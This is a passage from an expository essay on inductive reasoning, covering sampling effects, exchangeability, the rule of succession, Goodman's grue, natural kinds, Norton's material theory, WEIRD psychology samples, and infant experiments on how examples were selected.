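s(x) × P(x | h) / Σ s(x′) × P(x′ | h).

Suppose the net holds every large fish but only one small fish in ten. The probability that a caught fish is large is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 0.98, in the first pond and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71, in the second. A catch of ten large fish now favours the first pond by about 23 to 1.

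People often do not know what kind of net they have. Suppose the woman is 99 per cent sure that hers holds every fish, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it lets all the small ones through. A catch of four fish, all large, favours the first pond by about 36 to 1, but a catch of ten large fish favours it by only 12 to 1, and a catch of thirty by 1.1 to 1. A long run without a small fish would be surprising in either pond if the net were sound, so it is mainly evidence that the mesh is coarse.

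Astronomers have a similar problem, because a telescope that detects only light above a certain brightness misses more faint objects at greater distances. According to KIPAC's *Notes* for astronomy students, astronomers have to work out whether they can ignore what is missing and, if they can't, model it and average over what they don't know.

Another way to allow for the mesh is to make a narrower claim. In a review of Eddington's book, the philosopher C. D. Broad says the generalisation should have been about the fish "that I can catch". Someone who has measured the mesh can be certain of this narrower claim without catching anything, but it does not help anyone find out whether the pond has small fish in it. Eddington thought that the fundamental laws of physics were like this, and that he could derive them, and even the proton-electron mass ratio, by examining how human senses and intellects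 work. One can accept the point about nets without accepting his view of physics.

Kotzen points out that it is hard to decide how much of the observation process to take for granted. If the woman takes it for granted that her net has a coarse mesh, she gets the right answer. If she also takes it for granted that she caught a large fish, that result is certain in either pond, and no catch could be evidence of anything. Kotzen also considers a prisoner who survives a firing squad. Survival seems to be evidence that the shooters meant to miss, but it isn't if the prisoner takes it for granted that they are alive to think about it.

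One solution is to treat everything the person has learned as evidence, and to multiply the probability of the observation process by the probability of the result given that process. The size of the net's mesh is usually equally probable whichever fish are in the pond, so its probability cancels out when we compare hypotheses about the fish, which leaves the answer we wanted. The prisoner's survival is much more probable if the shooters meant to miss, so it remains evidence that they did.

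### Strong and weak sampling

Suppose a wood has 100 kinds of mushroom, ten of them brown, and either all 100 kinds are edible or only the brown ones are. A child learns of three edible mushrooms, all brown. How strongly this favours the narrower hypothesis depends on who picked the three and why.

In *strong sampling*, someone picks the examples because they have the property. Suppose an expert who knows which kinds of mushroom are edible picks one of those kinds at random, three times. If only the 10 brown kinds are edible, any particular series of three brown mushrooms has a probability of (1/10)³. If all 100 kinds are edible, it has a probability of (1/100)³. The three examples favour the narrower hypothesis by 1,000 to 1. Psychologists call this the *size principle*: an example that fits two hypotheses favours the narrower one by the ratio of their sizes.

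In *weak sampling*, someone picks the examples regardless of whether they have the property. Suppose the child picks up three mushrooms that happen to grow beside the path, and the expert says they are edible. That answer had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it favours neither.

The islander came across water because it was near her, and would have come across it whether or not it was liquid, so the fact that all of it was warm is no evidence that only warm water is liquid. But suppose a merchant had brought her a thousand samples chosen at random from all the liquid water in the world. If every one had come from a hot country, she would have had strong evidence that water elsewhere is rarely liquid.

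Navarro and colleagues think that most real experience lies between these extremes, and give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5 per cent alcohol. If these were independent random draws from all beers, they would be good evidence that every beer is between 4 and 5 per cent. But two are the same brand, and all four are Australian and often sold in the same places, so a Belgian beer at 8.5 per cent should not astonish the drinker.

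Their model gives each example a probability θ of coming from strong sampling and 1 − θ of coming from weak sampling. If there are N possible cases and a hypothesis covers |h| of them, an example that fits the hypothesis has a likelihood of (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|. With θ at a half, each brown mushroom has a likelihood of 0.055 under the narrower hypothesis and 0.01 under the wider one, so it favours the narrower by 5.5 to 1, and three favour it by about 166 to 1. In their experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed some mixture of strong and weak sampling.

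### Exchangeable cases and the rule of succession

*Exchangeability* is the judgement that the order in which someone observes the cases carries no information about whether those cases have the property. A person who judges the tosses of a coin exchangeable gives the same probability to two heads followed by two tails as to tails, heads, tails, heads. They need not think the tosses are independent, so earlier tosses can change what they expect from later ones.

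The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a person judges an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases exchangeable, they reason as if each case independently had the same fixed chance of having the property. They may be unsure what that chance is, and their beliefs then average over its possible values (Poirier 2010, *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*).

*Exchangeable Random Sequences* gives a simple example of a coin that is equally likely to have a 75 or a 25 per cent chance of landing heads. After h heads in n tosses, the odds that the chance is 75 per cent are 3 to the power of 2h − n, to 1. Four heads in a row raise these odds to 81 to 1, and the probability of heads on the next toss from 50 to about 74 per cent. Fifty-three heads and 49 tails, in any order, have the same effect. The probability never exceeds 75 per cent, however many heads come up,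 because that is the highest chance the coin could have.

Laplace's rule of succession allows for every chance between 0 and 1 and treats them all as equally probable beforehand. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case is a success is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

To see why, imagine placing a marker and then n points at random on a line. A point to the left of the marker is a success. The marker and the n points divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and the next point is equally likely to fall into any of them. If s points lie to the left of the marker, s + 1 of the gaps do too.

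According to Zabell (1989), Laplace's rule of succession was the classical attempt to reduce some kinds of induction to probability, and John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it. After twenty successes in a row, the rule gives the next case a 21/22 probability of success, or about 95 per cent. But the probability that the next thousand cases are all successes is only 21/1,021, or about 2 per cent, and the probability that there is never an exception is zero. A person can have confidence in an unrestricted generalisation only if their prior gives it a probability above zero.

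The rule also assumes that the unseen cases are exchangeable with the seen ones. The islander could reasonably judge all the jars in her kitchen exchangeable, but anyone who suspects that temperature matters should not extend this judgement to a river in Russia. The judgement also depends on the property, and some philosophers use exchangeability to rule out the artificial properties behind Goodman's incompatible generalisations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs should treat cases as exchangeable at all. If a coin had landed heads, tails, heads, tails for a hundred tosses, most people would expect heads next, but someone who judged the tosses exchangeable would have to ignore the pattern.

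### The ceiling on confidence

Suppose a naturalist wants to know whether every nest of a certain finch species has blue eggs. The species nests on both sides of a mountain range, but she has been only to the western side. She considers three hypotheses. Every western nest she looks into has blue eggs.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After 1 western nest | After 5 | After 20 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
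| Every nest on both sides has blue eggs | 0.60 | 0.723 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Every western nest does, but only half the eastern ones do | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Only half the nests on either side do | 0.34 | 0.205 | 0.016 | under 0.000001 | practically 0 |

If only half the nests had blue eggs, the probability of finding blue eggs in twenty nests in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Under the other two hypotheses, the probability is 1. The probability that every nest has blue eggs is therefore 0.60/(0.60 + 0.06 + 0.0000003), or about 0.91. This is still ten times the probability that the east is different, and visiting more western nests will not change that ratio.

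In general, if a is the prior probability that a regularity holds everywhere and b is the prior probability that it holds only where one has looked, confidence that it holds everywhere cannot rise above a/(a + b) without cases from elsewhere. This is why the islander's confidence could not rise above 0.9.

The naturalist can still be almost certain that the next western nest has blue eggs. She should be about 95 per cent confident that the next eastern nest does (0.909 plus half of 0.091), and 91 per cent confident that all eastern nests do. If she mistook her twenty nests for a random draw from both sides, with half of all nests on each, she would calculate that the probability of finding blue eggs in all twenty was only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, if the east is different. She would then be more than 99.9 per cent confident that every nest has blue eggs. Her arithmetic would be correct, but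 she would have used the wrong likelihood, because her nests were not drawn at random from both sides.

The calculation also helps her decide where to look next. A case is useful to the extent that the remaining hypotheses give it different probabilities. The first few western nests were useful because they counted against the hypothesis that only half the nests have blue eggs, but by the twentieth that hypothesis was almost ruled out, and more western nests would add little. If she crosses the mountains and finds blue eggs in five eastern nests, her confidence that every nest has blue eggs rises to 99.7 per cent, whereas a single eastern nest with eggs of another colour would refute that hypothesis.

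If she had started in the east, five blue nests would have raised her confidence from 60 to 98 per cent, but only because she gave no probability to the idea that all the eastern nests have blue eggs and some western ones do not. If she had given that idea some probability, there would also have been a limit to how confident the eastern nests alone could make her.

Even after visiting both sides, she may suspect that nests at high altitude or in very wet years are different. Each suspicion limits her confidence until she looks at such nests. She can climb higher or wait for a wet year, but she cannot visit next century's nests, so some doubt will remain unless she learns what makes the eggs blue.

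### What convergence theorems promise

Bayesians often say that priors matter less as people share more evidence, and several *convergence theorems* make this precise. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) uses one that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose a person has a list of hypotheses about an endless stream of observations and gives each a nonzero probability. If one of the hypotheses is true, then with probability 1 the person's predictions of the next observation converge to the true chances. Two people with the same list will therefore come to agree in their predictions, even if they started with very different priors.

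The agreement covers only the stream they observe. Suppose the naturalist has a colleague who starts with a probability of 0.06 that eggs are blue everywhere and 0.60 that they are blue in the west but different in the east. After twenty western nests with blue eggs, both are practically certain that the next western nest will have blue eggs too. But the naturalist gives a probability of 91 per cent to eggs being blue everywhere, while the colleague gives it 9 per cent, and another million western nests would not bring them any closer.

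*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives a similar example. Someone hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to say whether it favours heads or tails and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination. Bayesians can admit this, just as the naturalist can admit that observing western nests will never settle the question about the east.

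Belot's objection is about problems where they cannot admit that they might fail ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Imagine someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block for ever. Any finite stretch fits both answers. Call the person open-minded if, whatever they have seen so far, further digits could still bring them round to either answer. An adversary can then fool them as follows:

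1. Show digits that repeat until the person thinks the sequence is probably periodic.
2. Break the pattern until they think it probably isn't.
3. Go back to the first step, and continue for ever.

On some sequences of digits, an open-minded person changes their mind endlessly and never settles on the truth. Closed-minded people do no better, because they eventually commit to an answer that later digits could prove wrong. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences. But by the convergence theorems, every Bayesian must give a probability of zero to getting one of the sequences on which their own prior fails. Belot finds it bizarre that Bayesians count this confidence as a requirement of rationality.

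Belot adds that for open-minded people the sequences that cause failure are "typical", which he explains with a game. Two players take turns to add a block of digits of any length, and the second player can always make the finished sequence one that causes failure. This supports his case less than it seems to, because the second player could also make the share of 1s swing between 10 and 90 per cent for ever, which nobody expects a fair coin to do. A kind of sequence can be typical in this sense and still have a probability of zero on quite reasonable assumptions. However, his complaint that Bayesians cannot allow any chance of failure does not depend on typicality.

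One reply is to reject *countable additivity*, an assumption behind the theorems. It says that if the possibilities on an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) points out that Bayesians who reject this assumption can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. But *Deceptive credences* (Gong et al. 2021) argues that the "modest" beliefs Elga and others propose can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, so they don't seem modest. *Pride and Probability* partly defends the theorems by showing that success is typical in Belot's sense for several natural classes of problems, but not for some more complex ones.

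For people with limited experience, the example of the coin's denomination matters more than the periodic sequence. The theorems give the naturalist no reason to be confident about the east, and she can say so without rejecting countable additivity.

### Where the prior comes from

The ceiling depends on the prior for "elsewhere is different", and observations of western nests cannot supply that prior. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, a prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions, which have no absolute justification. On this view, rationality requires people to keep their probabilities consistent and update them properly, but does not require them to start from any particular prior.

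Some computer scientists have hoped for a universal prior that would work for any pattern a computer could generate. Sterkenburg explains the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument against this. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always write down a digit to which the first gave a probability of no more than a half. The first program never learns to predict the resulting sequence, even though a computer can generate it. The argument doesn't apply to Ray Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses, but only because no computer can calculate that mixture.

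The naturalist can use what she knows about similar cases. If she has records of 110 traits that were uniform among the birds on one side of a mountain range, and 100 of them were uniform on the other side too, she can reasonably put the odds at 10 to 1 that another such trait is uniform on both sides. She should still ask how those traits came to be recorded, since ornithologists may have been keener to publish differences. She can also use knowledge of causes. If eggs need camouflage and the two sides have different predators, she should raise her prior that the east is different, and if the birds often cross the mountains to breed, she should lower it.

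The islander had no records of other climates, and may never have considered that water might be liquid only when warm. Leaving a hypothesis out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the naturalist had left out the possibility that the east is different, twenty western nests would have made her practically certain that every nest has blue eggs. She could guard against this by reserving some probability for possibilities she has not thought of. That would lower the maximum confidence she could reach, but it would not help her decide which nests to visit, because she cannot say what those possibilities predict.

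## Which properties carry over from observed cases to the rest

The naturalist recorded the colour of the eggs because she thought it might well be the same in every nest of a species. If the first nest had been eleven metres above the ground, she would not have thought that all of them were. A property is *projectible* if it is reasonable to extend its frequency in a sample to unobserved cases. Most people would treat egg colour as projectible but not the exact height of a nest.

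In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while in other cases a huge number of instances with no known exception do little to establish one. When a careful chemist reports the properties of a new substance from one specimen, other chemists expect every sample to have them. Europeans had seen countless white swans and no others, yet there were black swans in Australia. Mill thought that anyone who could explain the difference would have solved the problem of induction. Sample size cannot explain it, because the chemist's conclusion is better supported despite resting on far fewer instances.

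### Grue

In 1955 Goodman gave an example in which the same observations fit two generalisations that disagree about every unobserved case. An emerald is *grue* if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Anyone who extends "green" to the rest will expect the next emerald to be green, but anyone who extends "grue" will expect it to be blue.

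Suppose there are 100 emeralds, all green, and someone has looked at ten. The sample represents the domain perfectly with respect to green, since every stone in both is green. But all ten stones in the sample are grue, compared with only 10 per cent of the domain. This would be true however the ten were chosen, because for any sample that leaves something out, we can define a property for which it is unrepresentative.

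Both generalisations predict that the observed stones will be green, so the observations favour neither, as with "always liquid" and "liquid when warm". If "all emeralds are green" deserves more confidence, it must have had a higher prior probability.

Goodman argued that we cannot reject grue just because its definition mentions observation, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. A stone is *bleen* if it is blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed", and would find our word the odd one. A ban on properties that mention times and places would also rule out good inferences. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, point out that we can use a random sample to estimate what share of a group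 was born in France. Goodman favoured "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, which describes our habits accurately but does not explain why they should work.

### Emeralds in random order

Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, argues that we do have a reason to give "all emeralds are grue" a low prior, provided that we observe the emeralds in random order. Suppose we are about to look at ten emeralds, each either green or blue, and "grue" switches from green to blue after the fifth. The argument goes like this:

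1. The order is random, so the stones are equally likely to come up in any order.
2. Learning which stones are green would tell us nothing about when we will see them.
3. So, for any given number of green stones, every arrangement of the colours is equally probable. In other words, the observations are exchangeable with respect to green.
4. Five green and five blue stones can come up in 252 arrangements, and all ten stones are grue in only one of them.
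5. So the prior for "all grue" is at most 1/252. It is that high only if we are already certain that exactly five stones are green.

With n stones and a switch after the first k, the limit is 1/C(n,k), where C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k places out of n. If the switch comes after the fifth stone, the limit is 1/15,504 for twenty stones and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. "All green" has no such limit, because n green stones can come up in only one arrangement of colours.

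For example, suppose we are about to see four emeralds and think that any number of green ones from zero to four is equally probable. "All green" then has a prior of 1/5. If the switch comes after the second stone, "all grue" requires two green stones followed by two blue ones. That is one of six possible orders for two green and two blue stones, so its prior is 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/30. Seeing two green stones first rules out neither hypothesis, so "all green" is still six times as probable as "all grue".

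The limit is much weaker when few cases remain. If the switch comes after the ninth of ten stones, the limit is only 1/10. For Russell's chicken and its 300 mornings, it would be 1/300 if the mornings came in random order, but they do not.

A defender of grue can try to reverse the argument. If all ten emeralds are green, then the first five are grue and the last five are bleen, which is one of 252 possible arrangements of five grue and five bleen stones. If those arrangements were all equally probable, the prior for "all green" could not exceed 1/252.

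Neth replies that random order does not make them equally probable. Suppose you are about to see two stones, and are 60 per cent confident that both are blue and 40 per cent confident that both are green. Someone tells you that a certain stone is grue, which here means that it is green if you see it first and blue if you see it second. There is now a 60 per cent chance that you will see this stone second, because there is a 60 per cent chance that it is blue. Learning that it was green would have left it equally likely to come first or second. So information about grue, unlike information about green, can help you predict a random order.

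Someone could still consistently insist that green predicts the order and grue does not, but Neth compares this to believing in magic, since it requires an unexplained link between a stone's colour and a random draw. He does not say what justifies our view that there is no such link, and suggests that we may simply think this way.

The argument does not apply when the order is not random. Neth's examples are a dealer who chooses which emeralds to show while selling bets on the next one, and a mine where green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and so lie nearer the surface. The islander's experience of water did not come in random order either, so Neth's limit does not apply to the hypothesis that water is "liquid on the island and frozen everywhere else", which has the same form as grue. This is the right result, because the hypothesis is close to the truth in a Siberian January.

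### Whether observation makes a difference

Another way to exclude grue is to ask what the observed cases would have been like if nobody had observed them. A green emerald would still have been green if it had stayed in the ground, but it would not have been grue. According to Thorn and Schurz, Frank Jackson proposed this test in 1975, and others, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Jared Warren, have refined it.

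The test also works for less artificial properties if we apply it to other features that the observed cases share. Someone who has seen lobsters only on plates may think that all lobsters are red, but those lobsters would not have been red if no one had cooked them. The islander's sample of water fails the test in the same way, because the water would not have been liquid if it had been cold enough. The test explains what was wrong with her sample, although she could not have applied the test herself.

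Thorn and Schurz accept that projectible properties may have to pass such a test, but they show that passing it is not enough. Suppose no two emeralds have exactly the same mass, and someone weighs the ten in her sample. She then defines a property that an emerald has if it has one of those ten masses or is blue. All ten stones have this property, and would have had it even if she had left them in the ground. But if she extends it to the rest, she will conclude that practically all other emeralds are blue.

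The problem is that she wrote the list of masses after seeing the sample. If she had written down ten masses first, a random draw would almost certainly not have produced stones with exactly those masses. Thorn and Schurz therefore add a rule against extending a property from the sample to the domain when the evidence for it depends on another property that the reasoner knows is much more common in the sample than in the domain. Having one of the ten listed masses is such a property.

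They also tested grue-like properties in computer simulations. In each run, the program drew 100 objects at random from a domain of 10,000 and compared the frequency of a property in the sample with its frequency in the domain. For an ordinary property, the average error was largest when half the objects had it, at just under four percentage points. They then defined a grue-like property that belongs to sampled objects with the ordinary property and to unsampled objects without it. When every object had the ordinary property, the error for the grue-like property was 99 points, because every sampled object had it but only 1 per cent of the domain did.

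These results depend on how Thorn and Schurz wrote the program, which assigned the ordinary property to objects without regard to which ones it would sample. They acknowledge that if the program had assigned the grue-like property this way instead, that property would have been the reliable one. They think the program matches the real world because green is intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on what an object is like in itself, and drawing a sample rarely changes such properties. This is reasonable, but it relies on scientific and common-sense beliefs about colours.

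### Samples and specimens

In 2011 Godfrey-Smith distinguished between generalising from a random sample and generalising from specimens of a kind, two methods that philosophers often confuse.

| | From a random sample | From specimens of a kind |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases are needed | Many | Sometimes only one |
| How to choose them | By lottery from the whole domain | Any normal specimen may do |
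| What the reasoner relies on | The draw was fair | Members of the kind are alike in this respect |
| Example | The share of a city's pupils who walk to school | The melting point of a metal |

A chemist can find the melting point of bismuth without a random sample of the world's bismuth, because all pure bismuth melts at the same temperature under the same pressure. Pupils differ in how they get to school, so a city that wants to know how many walk needs a representative sample and cannot rely on studying one typical pupil. Much of the puzzle about swans comes from confusing these two methods. The Europeans who concluded that all swans are white had not seen a random sample of the world's swans, and swans are not a kind whose members all have the same colour. The black swan is a separate species, so the Europeans were generalising about too broad a group.

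Kornblith (1993), in *Inductive Inference and its Natural Ground*, tries to explain why kinds support generalisation. He describes a *natural kind* as a stable cluster of properties that nature binds together, so someone who observes a few of them can infer the others. He also thinks the human mind is well suited to detecting such clusters. Sankey, in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, instead says that the members of a kind share essential properties, such as a genetic code. He does not think being black is essential to ravens, but it depends on their genes, which is why someone who has seen some ravens can often predict the colour of others.

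A simulation by Thorn and Schurz gives this view some support. They created a million objects that clustered around eight prototypes and sorted them into categories that either followed the clusters or cut across them. The categories that followed the clusters gave slightly more accurate estimates from small samples. This advantage faded as the samples grew, as we would expect if kinds matter most to people who have observed few cases.

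Sankey argues that we should believe in natural kinds because they best explain why induction works so well. The philosopher Stathis Psillos objected that an inference to the best explanation also goes beyond its evidence, so using one to defend induction is circular. Sankey replies that the argument is only how we discover that kinds exist, and that the kinds themselves make induction reliable, whether or not anyone has argued for them.

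This reply works if a reliable method is enough for justification, as Sankey assumes. It does not help someone decide whether a particular group is a kind, or which of its properties are essential. Sankey accepts that people make false predictions when they get this wrong. He also admits that people reason well about trains and trams, which are not natural kinds, and that he cannot explain all such cases.

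Pust objects to Kornblith that such inferences from small samples are deductions from background knowledge rather than inductions. If a chemist already knows that all pure bismuth has the same melting point, she can find that melting point with one measurement. The hard part was learning that pure substances are uniform in this way, and she did not learn that from a single specimen.

This suggests an answer to Mill. The evidence that matters is how often other kinds have been uniform in the same respect. Suppose a chemist knows of eighty pure substances, each with a single melting point. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next substance has one too is 81/82, or about 99 per cent, so one good measurement will probably be enough to establish it. Suppose an ornithologist knows of a hundred groups of birds that each have a single colour in Europe, sixty of which have the same colour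 everywhere else. By the same rule, she should be only about 60 per cent confident that swans elsewhere are white, whether she has seen ten white swans in Europe or ten million.

### Facts that license an inference

Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, denies that any rule of induction works everywhere. On his *material theory of induction*, each inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject. Mill had written that what is true in one case is true in all cases "of a certain description", and that the difficulty is to find the description. Norton thinks nobody has found one that is both precise and free of counterexamples, because different subjects need different descriptions.

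His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. By 1903 she had extracted a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride from several tons of ore residue, and she reported that its crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride. She meant this to apply to all radium chloride, and other scientists accepted it without hesitation. Her samples were also in Paris and weighed less than half a gram, but she could not have generalised from those facts in the same way. A ban on generalisations about places would not help, since "all kangaroos are indigenous to Australia" seems a good conclusion from the known kangaroos.

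Curie could generalise about radium chloride crystals because mineralogists had spent a century working out which features stay the same across crystals of one substance. Their shapes and sizes vary, but they generally belong to a single geometrical system. Norton says "generally" because some substances crystallise in more than one system, and Curie took the risk that radium chloride was one of them.

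de Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, discusses another of Norton's examples. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can conclude that all of them do. If some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, we cannot conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is a chemical element, whose samples generally have the same physical properties, and "wax" covers many different mixtures.

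Critics ask how we know the facts that license our inferences, since those facts are usually generalisations too. De Grefte says that Peter Achinstein, Thomas Kelly and John Worrall all argue that not every inference can depend on a further local fact, because the chain has to end somewhere. Norton answers that scientific claims support one another like the stones of an arch, and that observations support the whole structure. This describes mature science well, but the islander's beliefs about weather, water and the sea also support one another and fit everything she has observed. Beliefs can therefore support one another and still rest on observations from only one part of the domain.

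de Grefte's own complaint is about justification. On Norton's theory, a person infers well if the right facts hold, whether or not they know about them, and infers badly if the facts do not hold, however sure they are that they do. de Grefte says that this commits Norton, like the reliabilists, to externalism, the view that justification can depend on things outside a person's mind. Since reliabilists can answer Hume in much the same way, he thinks Norton's theory has no special advantage there.

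Norton could require people to know the facts that license their generalisations as well, but de Grefte thinks this would demand too much. He says that nearly everyone knows that all water boils at 100 °C, but few could explain which facts about water allow them to generalise from the kettles they have seen. But water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Everest, so people who do not know that the boiling point depends on air pressure are likely to extend their experience of kettles too far.

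Even when a substance is uniform, only some of its properties carry over from observed samples to the rest. Pure water is as uniform as bismuth, and at ordinary air pressure its ice melts at 0 °C wherever it comes from. A visitor with a good thermometer could learn this from one piece of ice from a river in Moscow. The islander had far more experience of water, but only as a liquid, and water does not stay liquid in colder places.

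On Norton's theory, her inference to all water was therefore bad from the start, though the same inference would have been good for the woman on the planet that is warm everywhere. This conflicts with Hume's remark that the Indian prince "reasoned justly". One way to reconcile them is to read Norton as describing which observations really support which conclusions, and to judge separately whether a person was reasonable to think her observations supported her conclusion. De Grefte also thinks Norton probably meant to describe support rather than personal justification. But he argues that a belief based on an inference is justified only if the premises support it, in which case the islander could at most have an excuse.

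### People as specimens

Psychologists have often assumed that all human minds work alike. If they do, researchers can study students at the nearest university instead of a random sample of humanity. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan challenged this assumption in *The Weirdest People in the World?* They used "WEIRD" for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. An earlier survey of leading American psychology journals had found that 96 per cent of the samples came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population.

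They then compared WEIRD people with others wherever data existed, and found that the WEIRD group was often unusual. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students see a large difference, but San foragers in the Kalahari saw almost none in a study from the 1960s. An experimenter could have tested thousands more American students without learning that the illusion varies between populations.

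The samples have since become only slightly broader. Amber Gayle Thalmayer, Cecilia Toscanelli and Jeffrey Arnett checked the same journals for 2014 to 2018 and reported in 2021 that the American share had fallen from nearly 70 to just over 60 per cent. Most of the corresponding increase was in samples from other English-speaking countries and western Europe. They estimated that the journals still neglected 89 per cent of humanity.

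A finding from a narrow sample may still hold elsewhere. In 2018, Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological studies with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. Only about half of the original effects appeared again, but the results differed little between more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples. In these studies, weak original evidence was a bigger problem than the assumption that people are alike. But many of the participants outside the West were also students or internet users, so the results are weaker evidence about people like the San. Whether a psychological finding carries over has to be settled separately for each property, because findings about vision, memory and ideas of fairness may well differ in how widely they hold.

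People make similar assumptions about social groups. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* examines arguments for policies such as racial profiling and affirmative action, which project statistics about a group into the future. It argues that this step is harder to justify than it looks. For example, if a group's unemployment rate depends on how employers treat its members, the rate may change when employers or laws do.

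### Saying how far a claim extends

One remedy is to say which cases a claim is meant to cover. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that researchers include a statement of "constraints on generality" in every paper, saying which people they expect their results to apply to and why, and which details of the procedure they think matter. Someone who tested an illusion on students could limit the claim to adults who grew up among rectangular buildings, if they suspect that such surroundings cause the illusion. Other researchers would then know where to look for exceptions.

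Such statements are useful, but researchers can only mention limits they have thought of. The islander might carefully have restricted her claim to fresh and salt water in containers of every size, without mentioning temperature. She would be safest restricting it to the cases she had seen, but then she would not be generalising.

Another remedy is to believe something weaker than a universal generalisation. Schiller's *Genericity and Inductive Inference* argues that induction properly leads to *generic* beliefs, which attribute a property to a kind without specifying how many of its members have it. For example, "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though males and ducklings lay none. On this view, people who have seen many black ravens should conclude that ravens are black, and an albino raven would not prove them wrong.

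Treating these beliefs as generic fits ordinary speech, and it avoids the problem that no sample, however large, can rule out a rare exception. It also makes Hume's prince look less mistaken, since even people in Moscow might say "water is liquid". But generic beliefs are often too vague to act on. A merchant who wants to ship water in sealed glass bottles from the island to Moscow in January needs to know how likely it is to freeze on the way.

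## How people generalise from selected or limited experience

Mill wondered why a chemist can generalise from one specimen when Europeans could not safely generalise from countless white swans. People who have never thought about the question seem to draw a similar distinction. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked students to imagine exploring a little-known island, where they came across a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a people called the Barratos. The students heard about one, three or twenty specimens with some property and guessed what percentage of the others had it. If a single piece of floridium conducted electricity, they expected nearly all floridium to do so. They inferred much less from a single obese member of the Barratos, and their estimates depended more on how many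 members they had met. But they generalised confidently from one member's skin colour.

People are less reliable at judging what chance can produce. Nisbett and colleagues point out that a grandparent of nine boys can sensibly wonder why there are no girls, but the same question would sound odd from a grandparent of three boys. The chance of all boys is about 1 in 512 with nine grandchildren and 1 in 8 with three. Yet when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked whether days when at least 60 per cent of the babies born are boys are more common at a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45, most people saw no difference. Such days make up about 30 per cent of the total at the small hospital and 12 per cent at the large one. Nisbett and colleagues concluded that people reason statistically when they can see how the sampling works and that chance plays a part in it.

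How people generalise may also depend on whether they expect things to be uniform or varied. In *Two Different Views on the World Around Us*, Kwon and Nayakankuppam (2016) gave 150 students an article arguing either that personality is fixed or that it can change, then showed them records of a donor's gifts over two, four or six years. Both groups guessed about the same yearly average, but students who had read that personality is fixed gave a narrower range for that average when they saw four or six years of records. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments in which a short text changes later judgements, so this result needs more support.

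### The same evidence, selected differently

To test whether people notice selection, experimenters keep the evidence the same and change only how it is obtained. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports such a test with 130 infants, about 15 months old on average. Each infant saw a box with 16 blue and yellow balls visible through the front. In the basic version, an experimenter took out three blue balls, one at a time, and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and watched whether the infant squeezed it.

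| What the infant saw | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|
| Three blue balls taken from a mostly blue box | 80% |
| Three blue balls taken from a mostly yellow box | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Two blue balls taken from a mostly yellow box | 47% |
| One blue ball taken from a mostly yellow box | 82% |
| The same, but she squeezed the ball six times | 82% |
| Three blue balls shaken out of a mostly yellow box | 76% |
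| Three blue balls picked with obvious care from a mostly blue box | 73% |

Three blue balls in a row are unsurprising from a mostly blue box, but from a mostly yellow one they suggest that the experimenter chose blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. When the balls fell out instead, she could not have been choosing them, and the infants again tried the yellow one. The six squeezes rule out the explanation that infants lose interest in yellow balls after seeing many squeezes.

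Gweon and colleagues compared these results with a calculation. Suppose an infant thinks it equally likely that the experimenter is taking only balls that squeak and that she is taking any ball. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box and n the number she takes. If all the balls squeak, the chance that she takes only blue ones is βⁿ in either case. If only the blue ones squeak, the chance is 1 if she wants squeaking balls and βⁿ if she doesn't care, which averages (1 + βⁿ)/2. The ratio of the likelihoods, "all squeak" to "only blue squeak", is therefore

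2βⁿ / (1 + βⁿ).

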